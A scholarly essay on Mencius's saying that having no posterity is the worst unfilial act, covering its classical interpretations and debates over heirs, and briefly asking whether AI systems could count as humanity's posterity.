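# Mencius on having no descendants, and whether AI systems could continue humanity's line

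## The passage in Mencius and the question about AI

Mencius (in Chinese Mengzi, "Master Meng") was a philosopher of the fourth century BCE whom the Confucian tradition came to rank second only to Confucius. In a short chapter of the book named after him, he says that there are three ways of being a bad son, and that the worst is to have no posterity. The remark became one of the best-known sayings in China about marriage and children. It also bears on whether AI systems could count as humanity's posterity if they one day outlast or replace human beings. The answer depends a good deal on what Mencius meant and on whom later Confucians would accept as an heir.

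Eno (2016), in *Mencius*, estimates that Mencius lived from about 380 to 300 BCE, during the Warring States period, when regional states fought over what remained of the Zhou dynasty's realm. Mencius came from the small state of Zou and taught there until he was about sixty. Then he went from court to court looking for a ruler who would govern on Confucian lines. The king of Qi gave him a high advisory post around 314, but Mencius resigned after Qi invaded its neighbour Yan, and he went home to teach. His followers assembled the book, most likely after his death. It has seven books, each divided into halves A and B and then into numbered chapters, so "4A26" means Book 4, first half, chapter 26. Most of Book 4 consists of sayings without a setting or a second speaker. This makes 4A26 harder to interpret, because nobody in the chapter asks Mencius to explain himself.

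Filial piety (*xiao*) is the Confucian virtue of serving and honouring one's parents and ancestors and continuing their line. In the *Analects*, the collection of his sayings, Confucius complains that people in his day use the word for merely feeding their parents. People feed dogs and horses too, he says, so without respect there is no difference. In the same book, his disciple Youzi calls filial piety and respect for elders the root of goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mencius* quotes the complaint as a sign of how rare Confucius found virtue in his own society, and Youzi's remark to show how central the family was to Confucian ethics.

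Mencius also thought that feeding one's parents was not enough. In *Li Lou I*, a few chapters before 4A26 in Legge's translation, he tells a story about Zengzi, a disciple of Confucius famous for his filial piety. Zengzi always gave his old father meat and wine. He asked his father who should have the leftovers, and if his father asked whether any food was left, he said yes. When Zengzi himself grew old, his son served him the same food but did not ask this. If Zengzi asked whether any was left, his son said no, because he meant to serve it again. Mencius says that the son nourished his father's mouth and body, while Zengzi had nourished his father's will.

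A son continued to serve his parents after they died. In Legge's translation of *紀孝行*, a chapter of the early Confucian handbook the *Classic of Filial Piety*, Confucius names five parts of serving one's parents: reverence in daily conduct, giving pleasure when one feeds them, anxiety when they are ill, grief in mourning them, and solemnity in sacrificing to them. The last two come after the parents' death. Since the son will die too, someone must come after him to continue the sacrifices.

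In classical China the heir was a male descendant. The line of ancestors and heirs ran from father to son, while a daughter married into another family and bore heirs for it. The historian Kotera Atsushi (小寺敦, 2015), in *『左傳』における「後」について*, points to two early texts that allowed a man to divorce a wife who had no child, and adds that "child" there meant only a son. Kotera studies the word *hou*, literally "after" or "those who come after", which is the word for posterity in 4A26. In the *Zuozhuan*, an early chronicle that records the troubles of many noble families, *hou* can mean one or more successors in a kin group. So an heir is whoever takes the next place in a line, by birth or by adoption.

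### The chapter, clause by clause

The chapter opens *bu xiao you san*, "of unfilial things there are three". Mencius gives the number as if his hearers knew the list already, and he never recites it. Elsewhere, in 4B30, he counts differently. A disciple asks him there why he keeps company with a man whom the whole state calls unfilial, and Mencius answers with five kinds of conduct that people commonly call by that name. In Eno's translation they are:

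- laziness that leaves one's parents uncared for
- gambling and drinking, with the same result
- keeping one's money for wife and children
- chasing pleasures that bring shame on one's parents
- brawling that puts them in danger

Childlessness is not on that list, so Mencius does not seem to be repeating the common view of his time when he ranks it first in 4A26.

The next phrase, *wu hou wei da*, means "having no posterity is the greatest". Legge's "to have no posterity" stays close to the Chinese. Eno's "bearing no heirs is the worst" places the fault in a failure to produce them. The difference matters because scholars dispute what "posterity" covers here and what a man has to do, or not do, to be without it.

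Mencius then gives the example of Shun, a legendary ancient king and his favourite model of a good son. Shun married without telling his parents because he feared having no descendants. The example is awkward because telling one's parents before marrying was a firm rule.

Mencius ends the chapter by saying that superior men regard what Shun did as the same as telling his parents. "Superior man" is Legge's term for the *junzi*, a person of cultivated character whose judgment sets the standard. The important word is *you*, which means "like" or "as good as". Mencius counts the silence as compliance with the rule, without denying that Shun kept silent or saying that the rule was unimportant.

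Shun's case can be compared with a better-known exchange in the same half of Book 4. A courtier asks whether a man may give his hand to his drowning sister-in-law, since the rites forbid men and women to touch. Mencius replies that anyone who would not do it is a wolf. He says the rule stands, and that the rescue is a matter of weighing circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups this case with Shun's marriage as evidence that Mencius thought more pressing obligations could override ritual. That seems right about the outcome, but Mencius describes the two cases differently. The rescuer sets a rule aside for something more urgent, while Shun, on the wording of 4A26, counts as having kept the rule about telling his parents. This is presumably because a son tells his parents out of regard for them, and securing an heir showed that regard better than asking would have done.

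### Shun's problem

The fuller story is in 5A2, where the disciple Wan Zhang presses Mencius about it. In the Chinese Text Project's *Wan Zhang I*, an online edition of the first half of Book 5 with an English translation, Wan Zhang quotes a line from the *Book of Poetry* saying that a man taking a wife must inform his parents. He says that if this is the rule, nobody should have kept it better than Shun, and asks why Shun didn't.

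Mencius answers that Shun did not tell his parents because he could not have married if he had. Mencius calls a man and woman living together the greatest of human relations. He says that asking would have forced Shun to give up that relation and led to resentment between him and his parents. (The English version has the parents resenting Shun, but the Chinese can also mean that Shun would have come to resent them.) Wan Zhang then asks why the ruler Yao, whose two daughters Shun married, had not informed Shun's parents either. Mencius says that Yao also knew he could not marry his daughters to Shun if he told them.

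Mencius's defense of Shun depends on the parents' certain refusal, which he asserts without argument. Wan Zhang's next story makes it easy to believe. Shun's parents sent him to repair a granary, took away the ladder, and his father Gusou set fire to the building. They had him dig a well and then filled it in, not knowing that he had already climbed out. His half-brother Xiang claimed credit for the scheme and divided the property. The parents could have the oxen and the storehouses, and Xiang would take the weapons, the lute and Shun's two wives. He went to Shun's house to collect his share and found Shun sitting on his couch, playing the lute. Since Shun already has wives in Wan Zhang's telling, these attempts on his life come after the wedding and cannot be why he didn't tell his parents about it, but they do show what sort of family he had.

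None of this turned Shun against his parents. In 5A1 Mencius describes him weeping in the fields because they did not love him, and says that wealth, marriage to Yao's daughters, and even the throne could not console him. In 4A28, only two chapters after the passage on posterity and Shun's disobedience, Shun finally wins Gusou over, and Mencius calls this the great filial piety that settled how fathers and sons everywhere should behave.

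Mencius never mentions heirs in 5A2. His reason there is the bond between man and woman and the wish to avoid resentment, while in 4A26 it is posterity. The two reasons are compatible, since marriage was how a man got lawful sons, but they are different, and Mencius may have been collecting defences of a story that embarrassed him. The history blog Frog in a Well reports a similar view from the historian Mark Edward Lewis, who thinks that the story of Shun was not originally about filial piety and that Mencius was trying to explain away the unfilial behaviour in it. If Lewis is right, the ranking in 4A26 began as part of a case for Shun, and it is risky to read it as a general law about childless people. Mencius could still have meant it, and a defence of this kind only works on an audience that already thinks posterity matters a great deal.

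### The three failures according to Zhao Qi

For the missing list, readers have relied on Zhao Qi (108–201 CE), a scholar of the Han dynasty who wrote the earliest surviving commentary on Mencius. Zhao Qi says that the rites recognise three unfilial acts:

1. to go along with one's parents when they are in the wrong, and so let them sink into wrongdoing
2. to refuse a salaried office when the family is poor and the parents are old
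3. not to marry, to have no son, and so to cut off the sacrifices to the ancestors

Of the three, he adds, having no posterity is the greatest.

The item about abetting one's parents was orthodox, though it may surprise readers who take filial piety to mean obedience. In Legge's translation of *Filial Piety in Relation to Reproof and Remonstrance*, another chapter of the *Classic of Filial Piety*, Zengzi asks whether obeying his father is enough to make a son filial. Confucius indignantly replies that a father whose son will argue with him does not sink into unrighteousness, so a son must argue when his father is about to do wrong. Zhao Qi's wording is very close to this. The item about office is more practical. An educated man might decline to serve a bad government to avoid sharing in its wrongs, but Zhao Qi holds that he may not do so if his parents would go hungry.

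The list runs from the parents' character to their upkeep in old age to their care after death. This order is sensible, and it would explain why the last item outranks the others, since it affects every earlier generation as well as the two parents. But Mencius himself named only the last item. The other two come from Zhao Qi, as does the definition of "no posterity" as failing to marry and have a son. Eno warns that Zhao Qi wrote four centuries after Mencius and that nothing outside his commentary confirms many of his explanations. He may have been passing on an old list that Mencius also knew, or he may equally have put one together from sources like the *Classic of Filial Piety* to fill an obvious gap.

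### AI successors

An AI successor is an AI system that takes over humanity's leading role, whether or not humans survive. The leading role means making the decisions that direct research, production, government and war. A handover happens when that role passes from humans to AI. People might choose a handover, drift into it by delegating one task after another, or have it forced on them.

The AI systems most often discussed in this connection are language models, and how developers make them matters for any claim about descent. Developers start with an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people, including books, articles, web pages, conversations and computer code. Software cuts the text into short pieces, each a word or part of a word. The model is a collection of billions of numbers or more, initially set at random. During training, a computer uses these numbers to calculate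 how probable each possible next piece is after a stretch of text, then adjusts them slightly to make the piece that actually came next more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can write fluent prose and working programs. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its replies and problems whose solutions a computer can check, until it behaves like a useful assistant or can carry out long tasks by itself. Some of the training text now comes from earlier models.

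People make AI systems, largely from what other people have written. Some thinkers call these systems our offspring, although no one gives birth to them and they share no ancestor with anyone.

Whether that could make AI systems humanity's posterity in anything like Mencius's sense involves three questions. The first is whether an AI system can be posterity at all, which depends on what makes an heir: blood, upbringing, performing the rites, or carrying on what someone taught.

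In 4A26, the duty to have descendants falls on a son, who owes it to his own parents and their ancestors. Humanity as a whole has no parents in that sense, so anyone who says it has a duty to leave successors has to say to whom it owes that duty.

Even if AI systems could be heirs, and humanity did owe someone an heir, it would remain open which systems should succeed humanity, when, and with whose agreement. Shun's marriage makes the question of agreement especially pressing. He married for the sake of posterity without asking the people he was bound to ask, because he knew they would refuse, and Mencius approved. Someone who wanted a handover to AI without humanity's consent could try to cite him as a precedent.

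## What Mencius meant by having no posterity

Zhao Qi took *wu hou*, "having no posterity", to mean failing to marry and have a son. Song-dynasty commentators read it the same way a thousand years later, as did most people who quoted the saying. Wee's *The 3 ways children fail their parents in traditional Chinese culture* sets out a different reading that has become popular in China in recent years. Its supporters complain that people quote only one line, and argue that the sentence about Shun that follows shows *wu hou* to mean "not behaving towards one's parents as one should". On this reading, Shun's marrying without telling his parents is an example of *wu hou*, and being childless is not a fault.

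This reading appeals to people who dislike what Mencius is supposed to have said. They have good reasons to dislike it, but those reasons are not evidence that he meant something else. Many young people in mainland China are deciding against children, mostly because of the cost, and their more traditional elders quote Mencius at them. Wee adds that the demand for sons helped justify concubinage and, under the one-child policy, left China with far more boys than girls.

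### The sentence about Shun

The grammatical dispute is about one word, *wei*. The sentence is *Shun bu gao er qu, wei wu hou ye*, literally "Shun not tell and marry, *wei* no posterity". *Wei* can mean "is" or "because of" depending on its tone, and Chinese writes both with the same character. The traditional reading takes it as "because of", so Shun married without telling his parents because of the danger of having no posterity. Legge makes this fear explicit by translating the phrase as "lest he should have no posterity". The popular reading takes *wei* as "is", so marrying without telling them was itself the *wu hou*.

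The preceding sentence gives the popular new reading some support. In *wu hou wei da*, "having no posterity is the greatest," *wei* certainly means "is," and a reader can carry that sense forward without breaking any rule. But classical Chinese does not usually need *wei* to say that one thing is another. It can put the two side by side and close with the particle *ye*. With *wei* in front, the phrase looks like an ordinary way of giving a reason.

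The popular reading fits the end of the chapter less well. Mencius concludes that superior men regard what Shun did as equivalent to telling his parents. This follows well enough if the previous sentence gave Shun's reason, because the reason excuses him. But on the popular reading, that sentence accuses Shun of the gravest unfilial act, and Mencius then drops the charge without explaining why. The English version that Wee gives for this reading links the two sentences with "however", which corresponds to no word in the Chinese. Two chapters later, Mencius also holds Shun up as the model of great filial piety.

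Mencius's exchange with Wan Zhang in 5A2 does not mention heirs, so it cannot settle what *hou* means. But in it Mencius defends Shun's decision to marry without telling his parents and concedes no fault, as he does in 4A26 on the traditional reading.

*Hou* means "those who come after", and *wu* means "there are none" or "not to have", so anyone who reads the phrase as "not behaving as a descendant should" has to supply the whole idea of proper behaviour. Another reading takes *hou* to mean one's elders, so that the worst offence is to have no regard for them. Wang Haicheng (2024), in *Why No Offspring Is the Biggest Unfilial Piety*, rejects this because it confuses two words. The character in Mencius is 後, "after", not 后, an old word for a ruler. The simplified script now standard in mainland China writes both as 后, so readers of a modern printed text can make the mistake more easily.

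Wang defends the meaning "no descendants" by arguing that early Confucians understood filial piety as an ethic of the whole clan, including its dead, which needs people to carry it on. Yet Wang also thinks modern China should drop the maxim and keep the duty to treat one's parents well. Dropping the maxim seems better than retranslating it, because people can disagree with Mencius about childlessness without reinterpreting him to fit their own view.

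### The man who first made burial figures

The phrase *wu hou* also occurs in 1A4, where the popular reading fails badly. In Legge's translation, *The Mencius*, King Hui of Liang asks for instruction, and Mencius first gets him to admit that killing a man with a stick is no different from killing him with a sword, and that killing him by bad government is no different either. Mencius then says that the king has fat meat in his kitchen and fat horses in his stables while his people look hungry and some have starved to death in the open country. He says this amounts to leading animals to eat human beings. People hate to see even animals eat one another, so he asks how a ruler who does this can call himself the parent of his people.

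Mencius then quotes Confucius as saying that whoever first made wooden figures of people to bury with the dead surely had no posterity. The Chinese, *qi wu hou hu*, has no tense, so it can be a guess about the past, a prediction or something close to a curse. In each case, the man deserves to have no posterity. On the popular reading, Confucius would be saying that the inventor of burial figures surely didn't behave towards his parents as he should. But the man's parents haven't come up, and the remark wouldn't help Mencius, who wants to frighten a king.

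The next words of 1A4 also help with 4A26. Mencius explains Confucius's remark with *wei qi xiang ren er yong zhi ye*, "because he made likenesses of people and used them". Here *wei* can only mean "because", and Mencius uses the same construction, *wei* followed by *ye*, about Shun in 4A26. So 1A4 supports the traditional reading of both *wu hou* and *wei*.

In his explanation, the figures were wrong because their maker gave wood a human shape and then used it to equip a tomb. A buried pot is useful too, but it doesn't look like a person. Mencius seems to object to the maker's willingness to treat a human form as one more thing for a grave. He cannot be objecting to harm done to the figures, because they could not suffer. His argument depends on the maker's wrong being small compared with the king's. If a man deserves to lose his posterity over wooden likenesses, he asks, what should people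 think of a ruler who makes real people starve?

In the next chapter of Legge's translation, King Hui complains that his eldest son died when Qi defeated his army. Mencius may not have had this death in mind, but a threat about posterity would have felt real to a king who had lost his heir.

### A child, a line of descendants, or the head of a house

*Hou* in Mencius, then, means people who come after. This doesn't settle whether a man needs only a child to have *hou*, or descendants who last for generations, or a particular person whom others recognise as the head of his house. In most families one boy would eventually meet all three requirements, so the difference would not matter. It often did matter among the nobles of the *Zuozhuan*, the early chronicle that Kotera studied.

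The king of Zhou sent envoys to confer a piece of jade on Duke Hui, a ruler of Jin, who took it carelessly. One of the envoys, the court historian Guo, told the king afterwards that such a man would surely have no posterity (*hou*), and asked what continuation the duke could expect. Duke Hui had a son, who succeeded him as Duke Huai. But Huai soon put an old minister to death for refusing to call his own sons home from the service of an exiled prince, and a diviner said that Huai, too, could have no posterity. Both predictions concern the survival of a line, since neither man's fertility was in doubt.

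The case of Zhao Wu, a boy in the state of Jin, shows the difference between being a descendant and heading a house. In 583 BCE Jin killed the leaders of his clan and gave its land to someone else, while Wu lived in the duke's palace with his mother. A minister, Han Jue, protested that if men as deserving as Wu's ancestors had no *hou*, people who did good would be afraid. Since Wu was alive, Han Jue must have meant that no one held the family's place, not that the family had died out. The duke then made Wu head of the clan and gave the land back.

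Nobles sometimes arranged this in advance. In 504 BCE Yue Qi, an officer of Song, was about to leave on a dangerous mission to Jin when his steward advised him to establish a *hou* first, so that the house would not perish. Yue Qi already had a son, Hun, but making him his *hou* took a further, public act, so he presented Hun to the duke of Song before setting off.

### Kotera's survey of the *Zuozhuan*

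Kotera collected the passages in the *Zuozhuan* where *hou* has to do with kinship and sorted them by how the word is used:

- 15 entries where a person or clan has *hou*, will have them, or is to be given one
- 4 where someone speaks of a lack of *hou*, although the line in fact continues
- 9 where *hou* are lacking, or where someone predicts that they will be
- 19 where the word simply identifies a descendant or successor

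That makes 47 entries from somewhat fewer passages, because he lists a few under more than one heading. He then compared them with the *Book of Poetry*, the *Book of Documents* and inscriptions on bronze vessels, some of which date back to the early Zhou dynasty. He found that *hou* in this older material were always successors by blood, who were expected to lead the ancestral sacrifices. Much of the material consists of set phrases in which someone prays for his descendants or tells them to treasure a vessel.

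In the *Zuozhuan*, by contrast, speakers often explain in moral terms why a family has *hou* or lacks them. They attribute having *hou* to virtue, loyalty, diligence, righteousness or goodness, and lacking them to a lack of ritual propriety, reverence, caution or virtue. All 15 entries under "has *hou*" concern great officers, the hereditary nobles who ranked below a state's ruler, or clans of that rank. Kotera concludes that in this book a blood connection alone did not secure a *hou*. He tentatively suggests that the change reflects the growth of counties, which rulers governed through officials they sent out. These officials could not count on passing their posts to their sons.

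Most of these remarks occur in speeches, which Kotera warns may be later additions to the stories around them. He dates the book as a whole to the middle of the Warring States period, so a speech set in 662 BCE may not record what anyone said that year. The late date makes the speeches more useful for understanding Mencius, because it places them close to his lifetime. Kotera also notes that the moral terms attached to *hou* are prominent in Mencius, and thinks the two books are close in outlook.

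### Three heirs and how they were chosen

The first case is a murder in the ruling family of Lu. In 662 BCE Duke Zhuang was dying and asked his brothers who should succeed him. Shuya recommended another brother, Qingfu. Jiyou promised to support the duke's son Ban to the death. The duke let Jiyou know what Shuya had said, and Jiyou, acting in the duke's name, had poison put in front of Shuya with an offer. If he drank it, he would have *hou* in Lu. If he refused, he would die anyway and have none. Shuya drank it and died on his way home, and Lu established his descendants as the Shusun clan. (Ban did become duke, but Qingfu had him murdered within months.)

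Jiyou offered Shuya a future for his children as a noble house with a recognised place in the state. He could do this because he had the ruler's authority. It is not stated whether refusal would have meant death for Shuya's sons or only disgrace. Either way, the people who held that place were Shuya's own descendants.

In the second case, from 574 BCE, the state of Qi gave the Bao clan a new head. Bao Qian, a nobleman of Qi, had reported that a man named Qing Ke was slipping into the palace in disguise to visit the duke's mother. She took revenge by accusing the Bao and Gao clans of plotting to shut the duke out of his own capital. The court had Bao Qian's feet cut off and drove the head of the Gao clan into exile. To replace Bao Qian, Qi sent to Lu for Bao Guo, who had left the clan earlier and gone to work for the Shi family there.

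Bao Guo had an unusually good reputation as a servant. When the Shi family used divination to choose a steward, the result favoured a man called Kuang Juxu. Kuang gave up the post, and the income of a hundred households that came with it, to Bao Guo, saying that no luck could be better than handing them to someone loyal and good. Bao Guo went on to serve the Shi family loyally, and the narrator says this is why Qi made him the *hou* of the Bao clan. Qi chose him for the character he had shown in serving another family, but he was also a Bao. Leaving the clan to work for another had not made him ineligible, and nothing in the story suggests that Qi would have considered Kuang Juxu, whose conduct was at least as admirable.

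The third case concerns the Gao clan of Qi, which was in trouble again thirty years later. In 544 BCE a clan member named Gao Shu was holding a walled town in revolt, and an army besieged him. He offered to give up the town if the Gao were allowed to have a *hou*. Qi accepted and installed Yan, a great-grandson of Jingzhong, an earlier head of the clan. Gao Shu then handed over the town and fled to Jin.

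Gao Shu was a living Gao when he asked for this, so he didn't think that his own existence gave the clan a *hou*. The narrator explains Qi's choice of Yan by saying that people thought well of his ancestor Jingzhong, and doesn't mention Yan's own merits.

In each of these cases someone outside the family decided that it would have an heir, and in the two from Qi outsiders also chose the man. People could even offer the position as a bribe. In 516 BCE an agent from Lu who wanted a favour from a commander in Qi approached one of the commander's men, Gao Yi. He offered to make Gao Yi *hou* of the Gao clan and give him a large quantity of grain if he could get the commander to take a bribe. The fact that a man from Lu could make this offer about a Qi clan suggests how political these appointments had become, though Gao Yi, judging by his name, was a Gao himself.

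Kotera's finding that blood was not enough doesn't mean that blood was unnecessary. In all three cases the heir was a kinsman, and merit, his own or an ancestor's, helped decide which kinsman got the place or whether the family kept a place at all. Three cases cannot establish a rule, and a large noble clan could nearly always find a cousin to appoint, so people may seldom have had to consider an outsider.

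The closest the survey comes to a counterexample is a case about a government post. Zichan, a statesman of Zheng, warned Han Xuanzi, the chief minister of Jin, that "the person after" him (*hou zhi ren*) might not honour an arrangement about some land. Kotera points out that the next minister, Wei Xianzi, was not a descendant of Han Xuanzi, so a man could be "after" another in office without being related to him. But Wei Xianzi did not become head of the Han clan, and Zichan was not suggesting that he would.

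In Mencius's own example, Shun married to avoid having no posterity, so Mencius must have been thinking of sons born to Shun. He also seems to have meant Shun's own descendants and not only the survival of his father's house, since Shun's half-brother Xiang could have given their father grandsons. Mencius never asks whether Shun could have stayed single and named someone else's son as his heir. Shun had no need to try this, because Yao had offered him two of his daughters in marriage.

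## Why dying without an heir was wrong, and who was excused

Whether Shun could have stayed single and named someone else's son as his heir depends on why having no posterity was wrong. Mencius gives no reason in 4A26, but Zhao Qi, the Confucian classics and Mencius's own remark about marriage in 5A2 suggest four. The sacrifices to the ancestors stop, the body a son received from his parents is not passed on, nobody carries on his parents' work, and a man who never marries abandons what Mencius calls the greatest of human relations. A married man with a capable son of his own met all four demands, so few people had to separate them. A man with no child, or an unsuitable one, might meet some but not others.

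### The sacrifices

Zhao Qi himself gives this reason when he speaks of cutting off the sacrifices. The last chapter of *The Classic of Filial Piety*, which Chinese Notes prints with Legge's English translation, describes what a son does after the burial. He prepares an ancestral temple, presents offerings there to his parent's spirit, and sacrifices in spring and autumn, when the season brings the dead to mind. In the *Book of Rites*, these sacrifices are a purpose of marriage. Qiu and Cheng (2025), in *Would Confucianism Support Companion Robots?*, quote its statement that a wedding joins two families to serve the ancestral temple and continue the line.

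The custom rested on an older belief that the souls of the dead would suffer if nobody fed them, as Columbia University's *Selections from Mouzi's Disposing of Error (Lihuo Lun)* explains. Confucians kept the sacrifices, although the more rationalistic among them doubted that there were spirits to eat the food. Who can serve as an heir depends on what the sacrifices are for. If they feed the dead, the heir must be someone whose food can reach them, and a stranger's might not. If they are for remembrance, anyone who remembers the dead sincerely and on time would seem to qualify. In both cases the heir also needs an heir, or the offerings will last only one more generation.

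The Mohists, a rival school, doubted that Confucians cared about wives and sons for the sake of the sacrifices. *Anti-Confucianism II*, a chapter of the Mohist writings on the Chinese Text Project, mocks the Confucian bridegroom for fetching his bride in person and handling the reins like her servant. The Confucian answers that she will serve at the sacrifices and her son will keep the ancestral temple. The Mohist replies that the senior kinsman who heads the line may have kept that temple for decades, yet a Confucian mourns him for one year and his own wife and heir for three. He concludes that the Confucian dotes on his wife and son and calls it honouring his parents.

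This critic is hostile, and some of his own evidence weakens his case. He reports that a Confucian father mourned three years for the son who was his heir but only one for his other sons, a difference that doting would not explain. But he does expose a weakness in the explanation based on sacrifices. In a large family, a brother or cousin keeps up the offerings, so a childless younger son leaves no ancestor hungry. He may go without offerings himself, but that is his own loss and not a wrong to his parents. The sacrifices therefore explain why a family needs an heir better than they explain why each son needs one.

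### The body

In the opening chapter of the *Classic of Filial Piety*, Confucius says that we receive our bodies from our parents, down to the hair and skin, and that filial piety begins with not daring to injure the body. In the *Jiyi* ("The Meaning of Sacrifices") chapter of the *Book of Rites*, Zengzi calls a person's body something his parents have left behind. The same chapter tells of Zengzi's disciple Yuezheng Zichun, who hurt his foot and stayed at home looking unhappy for months after it had healed. He explained that parents give birth to a son whole and the son should return himself to them whole, and that he had forgotten this for a moment.

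A man can return his body intact without having children, so the case for descendants depends on a short line in the ninth chapter of the *Classic*, *fumu sheng zhi, xu mo da yan*. Legge translates it to mean that parents give their son life and could transmit no greater gift, which makes it a reason for gratitude. But *xu* means "to continue" or "to join on", so the line can also mean that no continuation is greater than parents giving birth to a child. On that reading, a son continues his parents, and that continuation ends if he dies childless.

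An heir satisfies this demand by being born, and a daughter satisfies it as well as a son does. Neither has to sacrifice to their ancestors, behave well or even know who their grandparents were. An adopted son, however devoted, satisfies it only if he is a relative, and then only in part. A brother's son, for example, continues the bodies of his adoptive father's parents but not his adoptive father's own.

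### The parents' work

In chapter 19 of the *Doctrine of the Mean*, a short classic that was originally part of the *Book of Rites*, Confucius praises King Wu and the Duke of Zhou, who completed what their father King Wen had begun and established the Zhou dynasty. He describes filial piety as being good at carrying on other people's aims and carrying forward their undertakings. Birth is not enough for this, because the heir has to understand what his parents were trying to do and be able to do it.

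In 5A6, Mencius says that Qi, the son of the ruler Yu, could reverently continue his father's way, while the sons of Yao and Shun were "not equal" to their fathers (Chinese Text Project translation). The Chinese for "not equal" is *buxiao*, literally "not resembling". So Shun, who married to make sure he had descendants, got a son who could continue the family line and sacrifice to him but could not take over his work.

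The *Doctrine of the Mean* is about what sons do for their fathers, and a childless man can do that as well as anyone. He needs an heir only if that work will take longer than his own life, as keeping a farm or a state always does. There is no obvious reason why an heir to this work should have to be a relative.

### Marriage

The remaining reason, which Mencius gives in 5A2, is the bond between man and woman. Qiu and Cheng collect passages that explain why a Confucian might rank this bond so high. In the *Book of Changes*, heaven and earth come first, then all other things, then male and female, and then husband and wife. According to the *Book of Rites*, the way of the superior man begins with ordinary husbands and wives. Other family relations grow out of the one between husband and wife, so a man who refuses to marry rejects their source.

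This reason does not require an heir. A couple who live together satisfy it even if they never have children. Shun could not have satisfied it by staying single and adopting an heir, however suitable the boy.

### Bad luck or refusal

Infertile couples did wrong if the wrong lies in having no heir, but not if it lies in refusing to have one. Burapa (2025) points out in *Revisiting Mengzi* that 4A26 does not distinguish between people who choose to be childless and people who cannot help it.

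In Chinese, the last item on Zhao Qi's list is three short phrases in a row: not marry, no son, cut off the ancestors' sacrifices. The other two items, abetting one's parents and refusing office, are things a man chooses. If the last item is also a choice, it is the refusal to marry, and the lack of a son and the end of the sacrifices are its results. On that reading, a man who married but had no son has not done what Zhao Qi describes. The results still matter, because they are presumably why refusing to marry is worse than refusing office.

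Many people in ancient China would not have excused the infertile so readily. Burapa, drawing on the historian Ann Waltner, reports a belief that Heaven or the ancestors withheld children from people who had some moral defect or had performed the rites badly. Confucius's remark about the inventor of burial figures reflects the same way of thinking. But on this view childlessness is the punishment for an earlier offence, and it would be odd to count it as a further offence by the person being punished.

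Infertility was also a weaker excuse than it may seem today, because a husband could take a concubine or the couple could adopt. If they could have done either but did neither, they had in a sense refused to have an heir. The most reasonable reading of the duty seems to be that a man had to do what he could to leave an heir, and was at fault if he didn't try. This fits Mencius's praise of Shun, who took an otherwise wrong step in order to have an heir. But it only covers people who failed to have an heir, not the harder cases of people who chose to do something better instead.

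### Bo Yi, Shu Qi and the Buddhist monks

Bo Yi and Shu Qi were princes of a small state at the end of the Shang dynasty. Each gave up the throne in favour of the other, and both left. When King Wu of Zhou overthrew the Shang by force, the two princes refused to eat the grain of the new dynasty and starved to death on Mount Shouyang. Confucius said they had sought humanity, the chief Confucian virtue, and found it.

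The best-known use of their example is in the *Lihuo lun*, or *Disposing of Error*, a dialogue defending Buddhism, set in the last years of the Eastern Han dynasty (25–220 CE). Its speakers are a critic and Mouzi, a former Confucian scholar who may also have written it. The critic says that no happiness is greater than continuing one's line and no conduct more unfilial than childlessness, yet monks abandon their wives and children or never marry. In Columbia University's translation, Mouzi answers that wives, children and property are luxuries. He says that Confucius praised Bo Yi and Shu Qi, who starved, and that nobody speaks ill of them for having been childless and poor. He argues that a monk likewise gives up the joys of family life in exchange for goodness and wisdom.

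Mouzi is right that Confucius could admire men who left no children. But Confucius praised the brothers for their integrity and did not mention heirs, so he may not have been excusing anything. In the historian Sima Qian's account, the people of the state put a third brother on the throne after the other two left, so their father did have an heir. Mencius called Bo Yi a sage (5B1), but also called him narrow and said that a superior man does not follow him (2A9). He evidently thought that one could admire Bo Yi without recommending his way of life.

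A Confucian has a better reply to the rest of the argument. Mouzi treats a family as a pleasure, and anyone may give up his own pleasures. But the critic accused the monks of failing their parents, and a man still has a duty to his parents even if he would have enjoyed fulfilling it.

Mouzi has a better answer to the critic's complaint that monks injure the bodies their parents gave them by shaving their heads. He cites Taibo, an uncle of King Wen, who went to live among the people of Wu and cut his hair and tattooed his skin as they did. Confucius still said that Taibo had reached the highest virtue. Mouzi also quotes Confucius on the rare ability to "weigh" a decision, the same idea Mencius applied to the drowning sister-in-law.

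Mouzi could also have cited Taibo to defend childlessness. According to Sima Qian, Taibo died without a son, and the brother who had gone with him succeeded him in Wu. But a Confucian could accept Taibo without accepting monks, because Taibo broke the rules about the body for the benefit of his own line, while a monk leaves home for the sake of something outside the family. By going away, Taibo gave up his claim to the throne, which let it pass to King Wen's branch of the family.

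The disagreement was also about what happens to the dead. Mouzi believed that the spirit survives the body, as a seed survives the plant, and that its fate depends on whether the person followed the Way. If he was right, the dead depend much less on their grandsons' food offerings, and a childless monk does his ancestors less harm. This argument would not satisfy a Confucian who doubted that the spirits existed but sacrificed to them anyway.

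### Ricci's defence of celibacy

Matteo Ricci (1552–1610), an Italian Jesuit who spent the last decades of his life in China, had to defend celibacy, including his own, to the same kind of audience. In his dialogue *The True Meaning of the Lord of Heaven* (1603), a Chinese scholar objects that desire is natural and hard to suppress, that Heaven's nature is to produce life, and that nobody has the right to end a bloodline that his ancestors handed down to him.

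*Celibacy, Chastity and Self-Cultivation in the Thought of Jesuits and Chinese Catholics* (2025) summarises Ricci's answers. He agreed that celibacy was hard and said that God had left it voluntary for that reason. He argued that God was master of the end of life as well as its beginning, so someone who wanted to follow God's will could not consider only procreation. On the bloodline, he replied that a man who does not marry puts off having children but brings virtues into being sooner. He also pointed to the Chinese custom in which some young women whose fiancés had died refused to marry anyone else. They too left no descendants, yet Confucians praised them and emperors honoured them publicly.

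This last argument is clever, because it uses a practice his readers admired. But those women stayed single out of loyalty to a particular man, which honoured the bond between husband and wife, while a priest declines to form that bond. The duty to continue a line also fell on sons, so it did not bind these women.

The claim about virtue has some Confucian support. The first chapter of the *Classic of Filial Piety* says that filial piety is completed by establishing one's character and becoming famous, which glorifies one's parents. A priest might do that, but it would not feed his ancestors or continue their bodies, and the *Classic* does not offer fame as a substitute for either.

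When the scholar raised filial piety, Ricci said that everyone has three fathers: God, the ruler and the father of the family. In a well-ordered world their commands agree. When they conflict, the son must obey the highest, and he is not unfilial if he disobeys a lower father to do so. Confucians already accepted that a son should sometimes oppose his father, but they held that he did it for his father's sake, as when Shun married without telling his parents in order to give them descendants. Ricci's celibate might defy his parents and leave them without descendants, in obedience to a God they had never heard of. Anyone who does not already believe in Ricci's God has no reason to accept the ranking.

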